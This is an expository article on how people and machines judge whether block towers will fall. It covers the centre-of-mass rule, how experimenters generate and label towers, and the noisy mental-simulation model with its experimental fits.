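# Will the block tower fall? Human stability judgments and their use as a test for machines

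## What it takes for a block tower to stand

A stability judgment is a prediction about whether a stack of objects will fall. Psychologists collect such judgments by showing people towers of toy blocks, usually on a computer screen. They use the answers to study intuitive physics, the everyday ability to predict how objects will behave without doing calculations. One account of this ability is that people run a rough mental simulation of the scene and see whether the tower falls. Another is that they rely on visible features, such as height. Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, an encyclopedia survey of the field, summarizes the second account as a rule of thumb, "If it's tall, it'll fall", and finds no strong consensus yet on which account is correct.

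Computer scientists give the same task to physics simulators, neural networks and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Success can mean being right about the tower, or it can mean being human-like, which is giving the answers people give, including their mistakes. Telling these apart requires knowing which towers actually stand, and for the simplest towers a single rule determines this.

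### The centre-of-mass rule

An object's centre of mass is its balance point, the average position of all the matter in it. In a cube of even density, this point is in the middle. A block on top of another stays put as long as its centre of mass lies above the block below, and tips once the centre passes the edge. For a classroom demonstration, van Woerkom uses this rule in *Making a slanting tower stacking blocks* to work out that the upper block can stick out by at most half its length.

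Taller towers need the same test at every joint. Groth, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeStacks*, a collection of 20,000 simulated stacks, work it out for single-column towers, in which each block rests on one other block or on the ground. They go from the top down. First they check the top block against the one beneath it. If it holds, they treat the two as one solid object and check that object against the third block, and so on to the bottom. The tower stands if, at every joint, the combined centre of mass of all the blocks above lies over the block below (strictly, over the patch where the two blocks touch). If it fails at even one joint, the tower falls. When the blocks above a joint have masses m₁, m₂, … and their centres lie at horizontal positions x₁, x₂, …, their combined centre lies at

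(m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

which for blocks of equal mass is just the average of their positions.

A staircase of equal cubes with sides of length 1, each shifted 0.3 to the right of the one beneath, stands with three cubes but falls with four. Measured from the centre of the bottom cube, its right edge is at 0.5, and the cubes above tip over if the average position of their centres is past that edge. The second and third cubes have their centres at 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.45, just inside the edge. A fourth cube at 0.9 raises the average to 0.6, so the three upper cubes tip over together.

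| Cubes in the staircase | Centre of the top cube | Combined centre of all cubes above the bottom one | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | stands |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | stands |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.5 | falls |

In a staircase of n cubes, each shifted by d cube widths from the one below, the combined centre of mass of the cubes above the bottom one lies n × d / 2 cube widths from the bottom cube's centre. The tower stands as long as this distance is less than half a cube width, which means n × d must be less than 1. With a shift of 0.2, four cubes stand and a fifth brings the tower exactly to its tipping point.

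The fourth cube in the example overhangs its neighbour by 0.3, no more than the others do and well within the two-block limit. Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics*, call such a block "locally stable", meaning that the blocks beneath it support it, although more blocks on top could still make it fall. Every block in the four-cube staircase is locally stable, yet the tower collapses, so checking one pair of blocks at a time would not reveal the problem.

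A tower can also stand when one of its blocks would fall without the blocks above it. A second cube placed 0.6 to the right of the first falls, because its centre is past the first cube's edge. But if a third cube sits on top as a counterweight, with its centre at 0.2, the combined centre of the two upper cubes is at 0.4 and the tower stands. Groth and colleagues note that nobody can build such a tower one block at a time from the bottom, because it would fall before the counterweight was added.

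How far a tower leans does not determine whether it stands either. A tower of five cubes stands when the shifts from each cube to the next, going up, are 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.49 cube widths, because the combined centre is inside the limit at every joint. Its top cube is 1.01 widths to the side of the bottom cube, so no part of it lies above the bottom cube. The four-cube staircase falls even though its top cube is only 0.9 widths to the side.

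A tower can also stand by only a small margin. The three-cube staircase stands, but a viewer who saw its top cube a little more than a tenth of a cube's width too far to the right would have good reason to expect a collapse. Towers near their tipping point are hard to judge, as are towers that look stable but are not, or look unstable but stand. People's and machines' predictions tend to differ on both kinds.

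Groth and colleagues assume rigid, convex blocks at rest on level surfaces, and they leave out arches, forks and multiple columns. The rule does not apply where one block rests on two others, or two blocks share a support, because there is no longer a single stack above each joint to average. Stability then depends on whether the forces at all the contacts could balance every block at once, which researchers usually check by computer.

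### Why experimenters use towers

Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, reason that people's intuitions about the physical world should be consistent because they have long experience with it, and note that people have no trouble stacking dishes. People also sense whether a stack is stable without effort. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, write that a picture of a stack conveys a vivid sense of stability or instability along with its colours and shapes.

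Blocks can also be stacked in a practically unlimited number of ways. Huang and Liu (2024), in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, estimate that a ten-block stack has at least 1.14 × 10⁵⁰ possible arrangements, compared with about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ grains of sand on Earth. An experimenter can therefore always show a tower that the participant has never seen. This makes it less likely that people judge each tower by comparing it with similar ones in memory. Smith and colleagues report that for two colliding objects, a weighted average of only 50 remembered cases is enough to match human performance, but they doubt that memory would suffice for stacks because there are too many configurations. The argument is weaker against rules of thumb, which a person could learn from a few towers and apply to any number of new ones.

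Whether a tower will fall has a definite answer, which researchers call the ground truth. They take it from a formula, a simulation without noise or a real collapse. Smith and colleagues contrast this with reasoning about other people, where it is hard or impossible to say what the correct prediction was. With a tower, an experimenter can identify each mistake and check whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

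*When it all falls down*, a study of how physical prediction relates to spatial ability, uses falling towers but treats them as one part of the much larger field of intuitive physics. That field also includes predicting how projectiles fly and how liquids pour, and judging how heavy objects are from the way they collide. Skill at one of these tasks may not carry over to another, so the tower doesn't measure intuitive physics as a whole.

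### Engines, networks and correlations

A physics engine is software, best known from video games, that predicts motion in small steps. It starts with each object's shape, position, mass and friction, calculates how gravity and contact change the object's motion over a tiny interval, and repeats. The engine that Hamrick and colleagues used took 1,500 steps per simulated second. It can handle arches and crooked piles as readily as single columns. These engines are approximate. Smith and colleagues explain that game engines gain speed by keeping each step plausible without explicitly modelling principles such as the conservation of energy.

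A neural network is a program with very many adjustable values, which training tunes until the program's outputs match known answers on a set of examples. Groth and colleagues trained networks on pictures of stacks, each labelled stable or unstable. They did not give the networks the centre-of-mass rule or the positions of the blocks, so any information the networks used to judge a stack had to come from the images.

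A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive linear relation. In tower research, the two sets are typically people's average ratings of towers and a model's predictions for the same towers.

A constant difference between two sets of values does not affect their correlation coefficient, so a high correlation can be misleading. Huang and Liu asked people to rate the stability of 60 stacks, half of them stable. The ratings correlated at 0.70 with a simulation in which gravity pointed straight down, but the participants were clearly biased towards predicting a collapse, whether or not the stack was stable. They ranked the stacks roughly in the right order but generally rated them as less stable than they were.

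### From curved tubes to towers

Early studies of intuitive physics used moving objects rather than block towers, and people did poorly in them. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University gave 47 students diagrams of balls on curved paths and asked how each ball would move once the forces bending its path were gone. The correct answer is always a straight line. According to *Naive physics*, a December 1980 news report in The Christian Science Monitor, 33% of the students drew a ball that kept curving after it left a C-shaped tube, 51% did so for a spiral tube, and 30% made the same mistake about a ball on a string. Most of these students had taken a physics course. McCloskey's 1983 article for general readers, *Intuitive Physics* in Scientific American, linked such errors to a theory from the centuries before Newton, in which a moving object carries an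 "impetus" that keeps it on its path. Other psychologists studied how people judge which of two colliding objects is heavier and concluded that they rely on crude rules of thumb.

Studies soon showed that people's answers depended on how the question was asked. In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) showed 80 students a spiral tube and asked them to draw the path of what came out. For water, as from a garden hose, 53 students correctly drew a straight path, but only 31 did so for a metal ball. Getting the water problem right did not reliably help students with the ball. The psychologists proposed that people first look for a relevant experience and use their (often faulty) formal ideas of mechanics only when they find none. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found that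 adults were better at picking out the correct path from a curved tube when they saw the event in motion. Smith and colleagues suspect that diagrams and requests for explanation engage a different mental system from the one that predicts real events. They are proponents of mental simulation, and this interpretation protects their theory from the older evidence, but the water and motion results independently support the interpretation.

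*The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy* (Baillargeon, 2002) summarises experiments in which infants saw a box in various positions relative to a platform. The method relies on the finding that infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. At 3 months they expect the box to stay up if it touches the platform anywhere, even on the side. By about 5 months they expect it to stay up only if it is on top. At 6.5 months they also expect a large part of its underside to rest on the platform, and at 12.5 months they take the shape of a lopsided box into account, which comes close to the two-block form of the centre-of-mass rule. Researchers still disagree about what the longer looks mean. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* lists expectations about physics, simpler responses to the visual display and a drive to explore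 whatever is surprising as rival explanations. A single box on a platform also poses only the local problem, so these experiments don't show how anyone judges a tower in which every block is locally stable.

Hamrick and colleagues studied that kind of scene in 2011. They argued that earlier theories had little to offer on complicated arrangements of objects, which people handle every day. They showed participants virtual towers of ten blocks, with a camera circling each tower for three and a half seconds before a screen hid it, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7 on the question "Will this tower fall?" In the main experiment, where participants saw after each answer whether the tower fell, they classified only 66% of the towers correctly. The researchers then compared the ratings with the output of a physics engine that received slightly inaccurate block positions. The engine's predictions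 followed the ratings closely, and they were impressed that it did so better with inaccurate positions than with exact ones. This work led to the hypothesis of an intuitive physics engine, a mental simulator that runs approximate physics on an uncertain picture of the scene.

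## How experimenters make towers, correct answers and questions

### Generating the towers

Hamrick and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) generated ten-block towers with a computer program that placed blocks of 20 × 20 × 60 cm one at a time, in random positions and orientations. The centre of each block had to lie within a 60 × 60 cm square, which kept the pile compact, and each block had to be locally stable when the program placed it. The researchers then drew 60 towers at random, 33 that stood and 27 that fell.

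The second condition removes the easiest towers, where one block clearly has too little support under it. It also removes every tower that needs a counterweight, since the program builds from the bottom up. An MIT tower falls only because of the combined weight of several blocks.

Other researchers use single columns. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, stacked four cubes with sides of 1 m. They found that 75% of the columns were likely to fall if they spread the cubes' positions evenly over the possible range. To get equal numbers of standing and falling columns, they drew the offset between each cube and the one below it from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.29 m, which made small offsets the most common.

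The right spread depends on the number of cubes, because offsets accumulate. If the offsets in one horizontal direction are d₁, d₂ and d₃, going up, the combined centre of the upper three cubes lies at

d₁ + ⅔d₂ + ⅓d₃

from the centre of the bottom cube. This sum has a standard deviation of 0.36 m, compared with 0.29 m for a single offset. It stays within the 0.5 m limit about 83% of the time in one direction and, if the two horizontal directions are independent, about 69% of the time in both. The two upper joints must hold as well, which brings the share of standing columns down to roughly half. A fifth cube would lower it further, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted the spread whenever they changed the number of cubes.

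By the same arithmetic, about four in ten of these columns contain at least one cube whose centre lies beyond the edge of the cube below. The MIT program would have rejected all of them. Someone who compared only neighbouring blocks would be right about most of Zhang and colleagues' columns. The same person would call every MIT tower stable, and so be right about 33 of the 60.

Huang and Liu also wanted to control height. Their program first fixes the area in which blocks may land, and a smaller area generally gives a taller stack for the same number of blocks. It then drops the blocks at random positions and adjusts how far neighbouring blocks overlap, since larger overlaps tend to make a stack stable. This adjustment saves computing time because fewer stacks have to be discarded. Of the 60 stacks they showed to participants, 34 stood and 26 fell.

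### What designers vary

In *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019), Li, Leonardis and colleagues varied three properties of their towers: the number of blocks (4, 6, 10 or 14), the depth (a single layer facing the camera or several layers), and the block sizes (equal or slightly different). They generated 1,000 scenes for each of the 16 combinations. The stability of the whole tower can depend on the small gaps that unequal blocks leave.

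More blocks generally made the task harder, but depth had a mixed effect. With four equal blocks, people were right about 79% of the single-layer towers and 94% of the deeper ones. With 14 equal blocks, they were right about 72% and 69%. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in a neural network. They attributed it to two opposing effects: letting blocks spread backwards makes a tower lower, but the blocks also hide one another, and the hiding matters more in large towers. Only eight people took part, so each percentage is based on 48 answers, and the three-point difference for the large towers is weak evidence of a real effect.

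*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) uses simple towers of two to four blocks in which only the top block is out of place. If the blocks are equal cubes and the top one is off centre by d, the combined centre of the top two blocks is off by d/2, and that of the top three by d/3. The top block therefore always tips first, so the correct answer depends only on whether its centre is past the edge of the block below, as in a two-block tower.

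The weight of the blocks can change while their arrangement stays the same. Hamrick (2012), in *Physical Reasoning in Complex Scenes is Sensitive to Mass*, made half the blocks in each tower look like black stone and half like white plastic, with the stone ten times as heavy. She showed each of 48 arrangements with two different assignments of heavy and light blocks. The four-cube staircase with shifts of 0.3 shows why this can matter. It collapses when the cubes weigh the same, but if the second cube from the bottom is ten times as heavy as the others, the combined centre of the upper three moves to

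(10 × 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 12 = 0.375

and the staircase stands. Its height, width and outline have not changed, so a person who judged by shape alone would give the same answer both times.

The view of the tower matters too. In the 2011 experiments, the camera travelled halfway round the tower, and participants then answered from memory. In *When it all falls down*, Mitko and Fischer moved the camera in a full circle over six seconds and left the last frame visible until the participant answered. Li and colleagues showed one still picture from the front. They avoided the coloured blocks of the MIT towers because they wanted the outlines to be hard to pick out.

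A block's shift towards or away from the camera is harder to see in a still picture than a sideways shift, so a wrong answer may come from misjudging depth rather than misunderstanding physics. Zhang and colleagues varied the camera's position and tilt from picture to picture to test how well their models performed under these changes. Their simulator received three views of each tower, 45 degrees apart, while people judged single images, which gave the simulator an advantage in locating the blocks.

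### Deciding which towers fall

For a single column, the centre-of-mass formula gives the correct label without simulation. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Human Stability Judgments are Mimicked by Deep Nets*, used it on columns of two to six blocks and published measurements for a sample of them. One six-block tower is labelled "unstable" because the combined centre of mass of the blocks above its worst joint is 0.50015 block widths from the centre of the block below, and the limit is 0.5. With toy cubes 4 cm wide, the excess would be about six thousandths of a millimetre, so nobody could tell by looking that the tower is unstable. Another six-block tower stands with a worst value of 0.491, although one of its blocks is centred 0.85 widths to the side of its neighbour and stays up only because of the blocks above.

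The correct answer for an MIT-style pile has to come from a simulation. The experimenter loads the exact block positions into a physics engine, switches on gravity, usually for two seconds, and checks whether any block has moved more than a threshold distance. Li and colleagues explain that blocks shift slightly during the simulation even in a standing tower, so a threshold of zero would mislabel many stable towers. They chose their threshold by trying it on a small set of towers.

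| Study | Simulated time | The tower counts as fallen if | Threshold as a share of the block's shortest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and colleagues | 2 seconds | any block moves more than 0.1 m | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues (simulator only) | 2 seconds | the top cube ends more than 0.2 m higher or lower | 20% |
| Huang and Liu | 500 steps | any block moves more than 0.01 units | 2.5% |

Huang and Liu's threshold is twenty times stricter than the MIT one, relative to block size. Hamrick and colleagues report that nearby values of the threshold and the simulated time made little difference to their results. This suggests that averages over 60 towers are reliable, but the label of a single tower near its tipping point can still change.

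Such a tower starts to fall very slowly. Suppose three aligned cubes with sides of 1 m sit on a fourth, 0.505 m off centre, which is 5 mm past the limit. They tip together about the edge of the bottom cube, and for small angles the tilt after t seconds is approximately

(ε / h) × (cosh(λt) − 1)

Here ε is the 5 mm excess, h is the height of their combined centre above the edge (1.5 m), λ is about 2.2 per second for a body of this shape, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. After two seconds the tilt is about 7 degrees, and the top cube has moved roughly 30 cm sideways but dropped only 2 cm. The tower falls according to the formula, and also under a rule that counts any movement of more than 0.1 m as a fall. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, which uses only the top cube's height, it is still standing when the simulation ends. If the simulation ran for one more second,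 the tower would count as fallen under all three.

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to label the towers and the height rule only inside the simulator they were testing. With no noise added, the simulator agreed with the formula on 94.2% of 1,000 towers. Some of the 58 disagreements may come from errors in the simulator's vision system, which estimated block positions from images, so the two rules themselves may disagree on fewer towers.

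Friction also varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.2, so a block starts to slide on a slope of about 11 degrees. Huang and Liu set it to 1, which raises that angle to 45 degrees. On level blocks with only gravity acting, friction doesn't affect whether a column begins to tip. But once the column has tilted, low friction lets the upper blocks slide off early, which can push a borderline tower past the threshold before time runs out. Friction also affects where the blocks land.

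Physics engines also differ in their small errors. Zhang and colleagues advanced their simulation in steps of 10 milliseconds, fifteen times longer than those in the 2011 MIT study. An engine cannot be relied on to reproduce the formula's answer for a tower like Conwell and colleagues' borderline case, because an excess of 0.00015 block widths is far smaller than the movement that researchers deliberately ignore.

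Even the written rule can mislead someone who wants to repeat a study. *To Fall Or Not To Fall* (Li, Azimi and colleagues, 2016) describes a tower as unstable if any block moves, but its formula joins the blocks with a logical "and", which would require every block to move. The 2019 version uses "or" instead. The two formulas would give opposite labels to a tower in which only one block moves.

A two-way label of "stable" or "unstable" doesn't show how much of a tower falls. When Hamrick and colleagues compared people with their simulator, they used the proportion of the tower left standing, because a complete collapse indicates less stability than the loss of one block. By this measure, a ten-block tower that loses one block is 90% stable, although its label is "unstable".

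Labels can also come from real blocks. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, combined simulated towers with real wooden ones, and the 2026 vision-language study tests its models on their photographs. Li and colleagues tried by hand every position where their robot might place a block and recorded whether the structure held. With real blocks, experimenters don't have to choose a physics engine or a friction value, but the blocks are never perfectly even and cannot be placed with perfect accuracy. An unstable tower also has to be held up until the picture is taken. Mitko and Fischer give this as one reason for using computer graphics, which can show a tower just before it falls with no support in view.

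### Asking the question

The simplest type of question has two possible answers. Conwell and colleagues asked 81 online participants whether each tower was stable or unstable, and gave each person towers of only one size. Such answers are easy to score, but they don't distinguish a guess from a firm conviction unless they are averaged over many people.

Rating scales let participants report their confidence directly. On the MIT scale, 1 meant that the tower would definitely fall and 7 that it definitely would not. Li and colleagues used a five-point scale and specified that "unstable" meant at least one block would move or fall, the same criterion they used to label the towers. The MIT question, "Will this tower fall?", left participants to decide whether one lost block counted. Huang and Liu used an eight-point scale, from 0 to 7, which had no neutral option.

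To calculate accuracy, researchers have to turn ratings back into two answers, and they differ in how they treat the middle of the scale. Hamrick and colleagues left out every rating of 4, while Li and colleagues counted "cannot tell" as half a correct answer. Someone who is right about six towers, wrong about two and undecided about two scores 75% by the first method and 70% by the second.

In some experiments, participants predict where the blocks will go. In 2011 the MIT group divided the ground into quarters and asked which one most of the tower would land on. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, had participants turn a line with the mouse to point in the direction of the fall, so that their error could be measured in degrees. Mitko and Fischer coloured one half of the platform grey and the other white and asked on which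 side most of the blocks would end up. Every tower in these experiments falls, so a general tendency to expect collapse cannot affect the answers, and height alone cannot indicate the direction of the fall.

Battaglia and colleagues also showed people red and yellow blocks on a table and asked them to imagine a bump hard enough to knock some of the blocks off. Participants rated which colour was more likely to fall, on a scale from "definitely yellow" to "definitely red". The researchers made 60 scenes by combining 12 block arrangements with five tables, four of which had raised obstacles at the edges. A new question like this tests whether an explanation that works for "Will it fall?" also applies to judgments people have had little practice making.

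Participants who receive feedback may learn during the experiment. After each answer in the main MIT experiment, the ground turned red if the tower fell or green if it stood. Participants saw the same 60 towers six times, with new colours and starting angles each time, and were not told that the towers repeated. They could have learned the answers, but Battaglia and colleagues found no improvement over the session. A separate group that received no feedback gave almost the same average ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. However, everyone in the 2011 study, including this group, first judged 20 practice towers with feedback. Mitko and Fischer's participants had much less opportunity to learn, because they watched one practice tower fall and then judged 48 towers without seeing any outcomes.

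### Discarding people and towers

Online participants may click without looking. Zhang and colleagues added four obvious towers to each group of ten, two that stood and two that fell, and accepted only people who got all four right. Someone guessing at random would pass one time in sixteen, and someone who always gave the same answer would never pass. Mitko and Fischer kept 100 of their 129 participants. They removed people for reasons such as misunderstanding a task, working on several tasks at once or losing data to a technical fault, but not for poor performance on the towers.

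Huang and Liu dropped one of their 11 participants because his ratings correlated only weakly with the true stability of the stacks. He may have been careless, but a participant who consistently followed a bad rule of thumb could also show a weak correlation. Removing such people makes the remaining judgments match real physics more closely than those of an unselected group would. Including easy towers is a safer way to check attention, since even people using a crude rule should judge them correctly.

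Experimenters also select towers. For one follow-up, Hamrick and colleagues made 108 towers of equal height and used their simulation model to divide them into four groups, from very stable to very unstable. This guarantees a wide range of predictions, which makes a relationship between the model's predictions and people's judgments easier to detect but also tends to raise the correlation above what a random sample of towers would give.

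Mitko and Fischer ran a pilot study and kept only towers for which more than 55% of the observers' answers matched the simulated outcome. They thought a single exact simulation was sometimes a poor standard. If a tower is so finely balanced that a sensible person would expect it to fall the other way, they saw no sense in calling that answer an error. They therefore redefined ground truth as an outcome on which the simulation and people's intuitions generally agreed. From the towers that qualified, they chose a set ranging from very hard to very easy to measure differences between individuals.

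The rule suits that purpose, but it removes the towers that most people judge wrongly. Battaglia and colleagues included a delicately balanced tower that stood, although people rated it among the least stable in the set. Towers like this are the best evidence about how people reach their answers, because an explanation has to account for shared mistakes as well as correct answers. Battaglia and colleagues acknowledge that such towers may be rare outside the laboratory, since most everyday arrangements are clearly stable or clearly unstable.

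Selecting towers by agreement also makes it harder to tell a correct machine from a human-like one. Suppose only 30% of people choose the side on which a tower lands. That tower distinguishes a machine that answers correctly from one that makes the same mistake as most people. Once the experimenter discards all such towers, a machine that is always right will also agree with the pilot majority every time. Researchers can still check whether the same towers are difficult for the machine and for people, but not whether the machine makes the mistakes that most people make.

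The selection also affects how to interpret the 79% average accuracy in Mitko and Fischer's main experiment. This is higher than the 66% in the MIT study, but participants answered a different question and the towers that fooled most pilot observers had been removed. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* later used the same task and the same 48 towers, so the selection affects its accuracy scores too.

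## The mental-simulation account and the experiments behind it

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain predicts what will happen by running internal models, much as engineers simulate a bridge design before it is built to find out how it might fail. Battaglia and colleagues made this idea precise enough to test on block towers. They wrote a computer version of the intuitive physics engine (IPE), called the IPE model, and compared its predictions with people's answers for each tower.

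Smith and colleagues connect the proposal to older experiments on mental imagery. When people judge whether two pictured shapes are the same, their response time is related to how long it would take to rotate one into line with the other, which suggests that they rotate the shape in their minds. People also take longer to work out how a pulley system behaves when more of its parts have to move. But Smith and colleagues point out that people could solve pulley problems by reasoning from one part to the next, without imagining continuous motion. Such part-by-part reasoning is harder for a collapsing pile of ten blocks, so towers are a better test of mental simulation.

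### From a tower to a prediction

The IPE model starts from a three-dimensional description of the scene, much like a file in a computer-aided design program, that lists every block's shape, position and mass. The model doesn't extract this description from a picture, although Zhang and colleagues later built a version that does. Battaglia and colleagues gave it the true layout and then added errors to represent what a viewer cannot know exactly. Three numbers control this step:

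- σ (sigma) is the typical size of the errors in block positions. Before each run, the program shifts every block by a random amount, and σ is the standard deviation of these shifts.
- φ (phi) is the strength of small outside forces that a viewer might consider possible, such as a breeze, a vibration or a bump.
- μ (mu) is how many times heavier the viewer takes the heavy blocks to be than the light ones. It equals 1 when all the blocks are alike.

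A physics engine then applies gravity to the altered tower, and the program records which blocks fall. The program repeats this with new random errors each time and averages the results. Estimating a quantity from many random trials in this way is known as a Monte Carlo method. For the question "Will it fall?", the prediction is

(b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N) / N

where N is the number of runs and b₁, b₂ and so on are the fractions of the blocks that fall in each run. If a ten-block tower loses eight blocks in one run, three in another and none in two more, the prediction is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.28.

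Hamrick, Battaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Mass in Complex Scenes by Mental Simulation*, compared this average with two other ways of scoring the runs. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.75 for the average, 0.73 for the share of runs in which more than half the blocks moved, and 0.62 for the share in which at least one block moved. The margins of error overlap, so the results only weakly favour the average.

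The program can use the same simulated collapses to answer other questions. To predict the direction of a fall, it uses where the blocks end up instead of counting them. Smith and colleagues see this flexibility as a major strength of the account. A question such as "Where is the ball?" can apply to the current scene or to a simulated future one, so one simulator can serve perception, prediction and planning.

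### What noise does to a staircase

The staircases described earlier show how position errors affect the predictions. The calculations here are illustrations, not published results. They use σ = 0.2 of a cube's side, the value that Battaglia and colleagues found to fit people's judgments best. Unlike the full model, they allow errors only along the direction of the staircase, leave out the small pushes, and use the centre-of-mass rule instead of the physics engine.

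At the bottom joint of the three-cube staircase with shifts of 0.3, the combined centre of the upper two cubes is 0.45 from the centre of the bottom cube, and the limit is 0.5. Errors from all three cubes give this distance a standard deviation of 0.2 × √1.5, or about 0.245. The margin of 0.05 is only a fifth of a standard deviation, so the joint fails in about 42% of runs. At the upper joint, the distance is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.283, and the joint fails in about 24% of runs. The errors at the two joints are independent in this setup, so both joints hold in 0.58 × 0.76, or about 44%, of runs. The simulated tower therefore falls in 56% of runs, although the real tower stands.

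The four-cube staircase really does fall, and in the simulation it falls in about 85% of runs.

| Tower | What really happens | Runs in which it falls | Average share of cubes that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cubes, no shift | stands | 12% | 5% |
| 3 cubes, shifts of 0.3 | stands | 56% | 33% |
| 3 cubes, shifts of 0.367 | falls | 71% | 43% |
| 4 cubes, shifts of 0.3 | falls | 85% | 58% |

The last column is closer to what the IPE model would output. Its values are based on the assumption that everything above the lowest failed joint falls and the rest stays in place. The bottom cube never falls, so the largest possible value is 67% for three cubes and 75% for four.

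Noise makes stable towers fall more often than it makes unstable ones stand. The three-cube staircases with shifts of 0.3 and 0.367 are equally close to the tipping point, the first 0.05 inside the limit and the second 0.05 past it. The stable tower falls in 56% of runs, while the unstable one stands in 29%. A tower stands only if every joint holds, so an error at any one joint can bring it down. For an unstable tower to stand, the errors have to bring the failed joint back inside the limit without upsetting any other joint. The model should therefore be biased towards predicting collapse, as Huang and Liu's participants were.

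### Five experiments with one model

In the first experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, 13 people judged 60 ten-block towers six times each. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the IPE model's predictions and at 0.64 with those of an exact simulation, in which σ and φ were zero. Squaring these correlations shows that the simulation with noise accounts for about 85% of the variation between towers, and the one without noise for about 41%. People were right about 66% of the towers, so a model that was always right would have described their judgments poorly.

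People rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, although it stands. Most towers almost identical to it would fall, so the noisy model also predicts a nearly certain collapse. Battaglia and colleagues explain in the same way why an artist's carefully balanced stacks of stones look impossible.

Part of the noisy model's advantage comes from tuning, because the researchers chose the values of σ and φ that best matched these ratings, while the exact simulation had nothing to adjust. The best values were σ = 0.2, which is 4 cm for blocks with a shorter side of 20 cm, and φ = 0.2, about the force of a light tap. Nearby values also worked well, because position errors and small pushes affect the predictions in similar ways. For the same reason, we can't tell from the ratings how much of people's uncertainty comes from misjudging positions and how much from imagining disturbances.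 In the 2016 study, Hamrick and colleagues got their best fit with the same position error and no pushes.

Feedback can't explain much of the result either, since the ten people who judged the towers without it gave nearly the same ratings.

The other experiments were a stricter test, because Battaglia and colleagues kept the values they had already fitted and changed only what each new task required. In the second experiment, ten people predicted the direction in which a tower would fall. The model's answer was the direction of the fallen blocks' average final position. People's average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers, compared with 25% expected by chance. The correlation, calculated with a coefficient designed for angles, was 0.80 with the noise fitted to the earlier question and 0.61 without noise.

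The third and fourth experiments repeated the two questions with heavy and light blocks. As in Hamrick's 2012 study, each arrangement appeared in two versions that differed only in which blocks were heavy. The best-fitting value of μ was 8, but the true value of 10 gave almost identical predictions, so people did not necessarily underestimate the difference in weight. A model that treated all the blocks as equally heavy did clearly worse on both questions.

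The most direct evidence comes from comparing the two versions of the same arrangement. For "Will it fall?", the change in people's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the change in the model's predictions. For the direction of the fall, the correlation was 0.50, with a wide margin of error (0.18 to 0.75). A rule based only on the tower's shape would predict no change, and a rule that also considered where the heavy blocks are would be closer to physics.

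In the fifth experiment, ten people imagined a bump to a table holding red and yellow blocks. In one condition an arrow showed the bump's direction, and in the other people had to consider every direction. The researchers increased φ to cover bumps that knocked off anywhere from a few blocks to most of them. For the arrow condition, the researchers simulated only bumps within 45 degrees of the arrow. The task was unfamiliar, but participants saw ten simple examples beforehand and the outcome after every fifth trial.

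| Experiment | Correlation with the full model | Correlation with a reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| 2. In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| 3. Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (equal weights) |
| 4. In which direction, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (equal weights) |
| 5. Which colour falls off, no arrow? | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
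| 5. Which colour falls off, with an arrow? | 0.86 | 0.58 (ignores obstacles and arrow) |

The full model's answers had a correlation of 0.86 with people's. A model that ignored the obstacles on the table did much worse but still reached 0.68, so a simulation can match people's answers fairly well even when it leaves out something important. The gap between the full and reduced models is therefore more informative than either correlation alone. When the model kept the obstacles but ignored the arrow, the correlation dropped only to 0.82, which could be chance. Scenes that appeared with two different arrows give better evidence that people used the arrow, because the change in people's answers correlated at 0.64 with the change in the model's.

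Battaglia and colleagues also tested combinations of geometric cues, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These did worse than the IPE model in every experiment, including a follow-up in which all the towers had the same height. The researchers also had to fit a new combination for each task. They left open that people sometimes use such cues, and suggested that people may turn to rules of thumb when a simulation would take too long or need too much precision.

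### How many simulations people might run

A computer can run a simulation hundreds of times, but a person who answers within seconds probably can't. Battaglia and colleagues estimated how many simulations people run from how much their answers varied. The more noisy simulations a person averages for each judgment, the less their ratings should vary when the same tower comes up again. The variation was consistent with three to seven simulations per judgment, and versions of the model limited to such small numbers still made similar predictions.

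Hamrick and colleagues repeated the estimate in 2016, using the relationship

variance of judgments = (variance of simulations) / n + ω²

where n is the number of simulations per judgment and ω covers all other sources of inconsistency, such as indecision about which key to press. Suppose that single simulations of a tower give results with a variance of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means that no blocks fall and 1 means that all of them do. With ω at 0.25, the value the researchers estimated, the judgments would have a variance of about 0.22 if people ran one simulation and 0.10 if they averaged four. The data fitted n = 1 best.

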